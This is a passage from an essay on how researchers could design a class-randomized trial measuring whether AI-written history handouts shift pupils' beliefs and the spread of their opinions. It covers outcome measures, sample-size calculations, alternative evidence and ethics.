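Research that Juzek cites supports this only in part. The most notorious AI words may have become less common after attracting public attention, but other words that models favor continued to spread. People can avoid only the habits they notice. Teenagers probably also care more about having their own music or slang than their own explanation of the First World War, and few would know that pupils at other schools had learned the same explanation.

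## How to measure the effect on beliefs

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned school classes to model-written or conventional materials and then measured what the pupils came to believe. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible, since researchers have already run similar trials that measured test scores, motivation and teachers' workload.

### Three versions of one history unit

Suppose fourteen-year-olds in several hundred classes study the outbreak of war in 1914 from the same syllabus. Researchers randomly assign the classes to three groups. In the unedited group, teachers ask a chatbot for readings and worksheets and hand them out unchanged. In the edited group, teachers start from similar drafts but change them as much as they like. In the conventional group, teachers use what they used before. The researchers keep a copy of everything the pupils receive.

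Comparing the edited and conventional groups shows how learners' beliefs would change if a school switched to AI-written materials and its teachers checked the text. The difference between the unedited and edited groups shows the effect of the checking.

Each teacher should write her own request to the chatbot. If the researchers generated one page for the whole group using unedited chatbot material, they would create the very uniformity they want to measure. The choice of conventional material for comparison matters just as much, because the same chatbot pages could make beliefs more varied than one shared textbook would, but less varied than teachers' own handouts would.

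For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a Turkish school chain an AI assistant. Their pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, with no change in average achievement. But according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the control teachers could use other AI tools, and the researchers did not analyze the AI-generated materials. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to one assistant, and can't show how the two groups' handouts differed.

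Teachers may also rarely use a tool that researchers give them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in 86 schools in which teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. This still saved them about 49 minutes of preparation a week. But suppose a unit taught entirely from model-written materials would shift opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect is proportional to use. At 7% use, the shift would be about 0.01, and a trial would need roughly 200 times as many pupils to detect it as it would at full use. A trial that measures beliefs therefore has to assign the materials themselves, not just offer teachers a tool.

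### Why the trial should randomize classes

Randomizing individual pupils would be more efficient, but classmates hear the same teacher, share handouts and argue with each other. If half a class read that Germany was mostly to blame for the First World War and the other half read about the alliance system, the whole class would know both explanations by the end of a class discussion. The trial would then underestimate the effect of giving a whole class only one account.

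Individual randomization works better when each pupil uses a product alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) used this approach to test an AI tutor for science revision in English secondary schools. The researchers could lock control pupils out of the relevant content, and all pupils had already studied the topics in class.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that randomized 48 math classes within 12 schools. Many teachers taught both Gemini and control classes, so a monitor in each school watched for ideas or materials crossing over. The monitors recorded only two incidents, both involving a control pupil who sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. A monitor would find it much harder to notice a history teacher repeating a chatbot's explanation to her other class. A trial of beliefs should therefore use one class per teacher,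 or give all of a teacher's classes the same kind of material. It could also randomize whole schools, as Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales did with an AI lesson-planning platform in Bogotá in *Complementing Teachers* (2026). This reduces crossover further but usually requires more schools for the same precision.

Schools may be more willing to join a trial if every class eventually gets the new materials. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the control classes started using their AI tools one term after the others. This seems fair, but it limits how long researchers can follow the effect, because there is no comparison group left once the control classes have read the new materials too. A trial that tests pupils after six months would have to make the control classes wait at least that long.

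### What to ask the pupils

On settled questions, pupils should say how sure they are as well as what they think. One test item might be the false statement that Germany declared war on Serbia in July 1914. A pupil who thinks a statement is true with probability p gets a penalty of

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Being 90% sure of the false statement costs 0.81, and being 50% sure costs 0.25. This penalty, called the Brier score, distinguishes a confident mistake from a guess, and pupils can expect to do best by reporting how sure they really are.

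Historians should write these questions from the syllabus without seeing any of the materials, because questions based on one group's pages would favor that group. Pupils should answer them under supervision, without a chatbot. The trial across 19 universities dropped classes from its analysis of learning if their exams allowed AI assistance.

On an open question such as who was to blame for the First World War, pupils could divide 100 points among Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia and other countries. Researchers could use the answers to measure how much pupils disagree, even though no division is correct. Each pupil could then write one paragraph defending her division and another making the best case for a view she rejects. Graders who don't know which materials she used would check whether the first paragraph gives relevant evidence and answers an objection. A historian who holds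 the rejected view could judge whether the second states it fairly. Researchers need the paragraphs as well as the points because a class could come to agree for better reasons than before, or keep disagreeing without being able to say why.

The wording of a question can bias the answers, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers asked 391 people for their views on topics such as universal basic income, and gave a random half of them a negated version of each statement. A trial in schools could do the same. As the paper's title indicates, language models are not good at simulating how people change their minds, so they would be poor substitutes for pupils in such a trial, even though using them would be cheaper.

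The researchers should repeat all these tests several months later. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Those who first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini reported values more focused on personal interests than did those who read a fixed AI-written text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next task, in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared. A trial that tested pupils only at the end of a lesson could therefore find a large effect that disappeared soon afterwards.

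The longer a study waits to retest pupils, the more of them it is likely to lose, because pupils move. In Sierra Leone, 124 of the 1,547 pupils who took the first test missed the last one about nine weeks later, and 214 others took only the last one. A six-month follow-up would probably lose more. If one kind of material also made weaker pupils more likely to skip school, the pupils who remained in each group would no longer be comparable.

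### Separate tests for the average and the spread

A trial needs one test for whether the average belief changed and another for whether beliefs became more alike, because either can happen without the other. Rahman and colleagues observed both cases in one study. Right after the conversations, people's values had moved in the same direction but had not become detectably more alike. By the next task, the averages had mostly moved back, but people's answers were less spread out than the control group's changes would predict. People differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but they did not detectably agree more on which values to put first.

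The spread of opinions can also grow. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with AI models to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Among 4,088 Americans, conversations about policy tended to move average opinions in the same directions as the polls had. But the standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations and fell by 0.13 after deliberation. The rise did not clearly differ from the change among people who had chatted with the AI about travel (p = 0.07). If the contrast is real, discussion among classmates may make opinions converge more than the handout does, so a trial should also record how much each class discussed it.

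On settled questions, a larger spread can mean that some pupils are falling behind. The Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average, but stronger pupils benefited more. The results imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below.

The spread of answers can be misleading. On a yes-or-no question, the average determines the spread, so measuring the spread separately requires a finer scale, such as the 100 points of blame. Also, if bored pupils in one group divide their points at random, that group will seem to disagree more than it does. Asking some pupils the same question again a few days later would show how much of the spread is noise.

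Even together, the average and the spread can miss some changes in belief, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out about deliberation. If ten pupils switched from blaming Germany to blaming Russia and ten others did the reverse, neither measure would change. Comparing each pupil's answers from before and after the unit would reveal the switches.

Researchers should calculate separately how often two classmates agree and how often two pupils from different schools agree, because giving classes the same page can reduce disagreement between classes while increasing it within them.

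### How many classes it would take

A reasonable target is an effect of d = 0.14, the difference in readers' opinions between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia. If learners were independent of each other, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

learners. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With d = 0.14, n is 15.7 / 0.0196, or about 800.

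But classmates share a teacher and a handout, so an extra pupil from the same class adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pupils per class and ρ is the intraclass correlation, meaning the share of the variation that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.1, the result is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Each group then needs 800 × 3.4 = 2,720 pupils, or 109 classes.

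| Intraclass correlation | Pupils per group | Classes of 25 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 32 |
| 0.03 | about 1,380 | about 55 |
| 0.1 | 2,720 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 4,640 | 186 |

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for beliefs about 1914. Brunner, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *Between-School Variation in Students' Achievement, Motivation, Affect, and Learning Strategies*, give a typical value of about 0.20 for achievement in American schools, and cite an Australian study that found values between 0.00 and 0.03 for motivation in math. These figures compare schools, not classes. For beliefs that pupils learn from a single handout, ρ could be higher, because the handout makes classmates' beliefs more alike.

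Larger classes would hardly help. Even with unlimited pupils in each class, the trial would need 80 classes per group if ρ = 0.1. A test before the unit can help much more. If it predicted half of the variation both within and between classes, the trial would need only about half as many classes. Such a test may work for general attitudes, but many fourteen-year-olds have no opinion about the July ultimatums before the unit.

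Comparing both AI groups with the conventional one would take more classes, about 132 per group, because the two tests require a stricter significance level. If only half of the effect remained after six months, detecting it then would take four times as many classes.

The spread needs its own calculation. For opinions that follow a bell curve, the number of independent learners per group is about

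n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

where r is the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations. Detecting a 5% fall takes about 3,000 learners, nearly four times as many as the shift in the average. Having pupils in classes adds less here, because the correction uses ρ² instead of ρ and comes to 1.24. The total is about 3,700 pupils, or 148 classes, per group. A trial with 109 classes per group would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a 5% fall in spread, so it should not report the lack of a significant result as evidence that beliefs stayed equally varied.

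Three groups of 109 classes make 327 classes. If each school had three suitable history classes with different teachers, 109 schools would be enough. That is not many more than the 86 schools in the Aila trial, which had a grant of £433,589. The trial in Sierra Leone was much too small and would probably have missed an effect of 0.14, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49.

### Evidence that does not need a trial

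Researchers could look for a handout's distinctive errors or phrases in pupils' later essays. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, used a similar approach to test whether scientists borrow from Wikipedia. They commissioned experts to write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, published a random half and held back the rest. Later journal papers shared more wording with the published articles than with the withheld ones. They estimate that Wikipedia influenced about one in 830 words in related papers.

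Suppose 12% of pupils write that Germany declared war on Serbia when their handout said so, compared with 4% of pupils whose handouts didn't. The 8-point difference would suggest what share of pupils picked up the error from the handout. The main threat to this estimate is that pupils also use chatbots themselves, which may make the same mistake. Rahman and colleagues dealt with a related problem by comparing each person's advice with their own AI conversation and with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the person's own conversation. But people who borrowed more words did not shift their values more, so borrowed wording is weak evidence of a changed belief.

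A second approach is to compare school districts that adopt model-written materials in different years, much as Cantoni's group did with China's provinces. The main problem is that early adopters may differ from late ones in ways that also affect beliefs. RAND (2024), for example, found that urban districts were the least likely to train their teachers to use AI. The adoption date may also be a poor guide to when students first used such materials, because many teachers use chatbots before their district buys anything. EdReports notes that districts often lack independent information about what AI features do, so researchers may not know when the materials changed.

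Audits of common requests are much cheaper. Every month, researchers could send the main chatbots a hundred real requests from teachers, collect 50 answers to each, and count the errors and framings. This would show which mistakes many classes are likely to see. But an audit measures only the text, and companies can change a model without telling anyone, so last month's audit may not describe this month's handouts. Even during the Sierra Leone trial, Google updated the model after six weeks, and pupils used the new version for the last three weeks.

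Researchers can also make use of model updates. If an audit found that a common error disappeared in mid-November, they could compare classes that received handouts in October with classes that received them in December. This would work best if the classes were otherwise similar and were tested equally long after the unit.

Only a panel study that follows the same pupils for years could show whether small effects accumulate. Researchers might survey 11-year-olds every year until they turn 18 and collect a sample of their handouts, adding a new group of 11-year-olds each year. Comparing pupils of the same age in different years would show whether beliefs were becoming more alike. But it wouldn't show why, because news, social media and pupils' own use of chatbots would change over the same years. Pupils who read more AI-written handouts might also use chatbots more at home. Asking about home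 use would help, but pupils may not remember it accurately or want to admit it.

### Planted errors and pupils' opinions

Planting errors at random in pupils' handouts would be the most direct way to find out whether pupils absorb them. Li's group could give a faulty chatbot to volunteers who were college students or adults, but deliberately teaching children something false in a compulsory lesson is much harder to justify. Researchers normally correct a deception as soon as a study ends, but measuring whether the false belief lasts would mean leaving it uncorrected for months.

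Researchers could instead plant true details. Some handouts could mention that the archduke's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo, and others that an earlier attacker's bomb had failed to kill him that morning. The researchers could then check which detail appeared in pupils' essays months later. This would show how well pupils retain content from a handout, though it might overstate how often they absorb errors, since some would notice a false statement.

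The unedited group raises a milder version of the problem, because its handouts will contain some errors that nobody planted. Some schools already use handouts like these, which makes the trial easier to defend, but researchers who read them will know about mistakes that an ordinary school would miss. The researchers could decide in advance to remove anything dangerous or abusive, leave ordinary mistakes in place, and send every class a list of corrections after the last test. An ethics committee might reasonably demand earlier corrections, even if this ruined the long-term measurement.

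Consent is also more complicated when a trial assigns whole classes. In Sierra Leone, researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the pupils. A pupil can easily skip a survey on the First World War, but she can't easily avoid a handout that the rest of her class is reading. Parents should therefore know about the materials as well as the survey, although telling them exactly what the researchers are looking for could change how pupils read. Rahman and colleagues explained their full purpose afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

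A pupil's recorded views on strikes, religion or immigration could embarrass her or get her into trouble if a teacher or classmate saw them. Outside researchers should collect the answers under code numbers, let pupils skip any question, and destroy the list that links codes to names after the final survey. Even class totals can reveal individual opinions, since a teacher who learns that all 25 pupils gave the same answer knows what each of them thinks. Questions about 1914 are safer than questions about current politics, and researchers can still use them to test whether a page changed how pupils assign blame.

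Requiring parental consent can bias the results. Parents with the strongest political or religious views may be the ones who refuse, and their children may hold unusual opinions too. The survey would then make the class's opinions look more alike than they are. Comparing groups would remove much of this bias only if similar families refused in each group, so researchers should ask for consent before anyone knows which materials a class will get.
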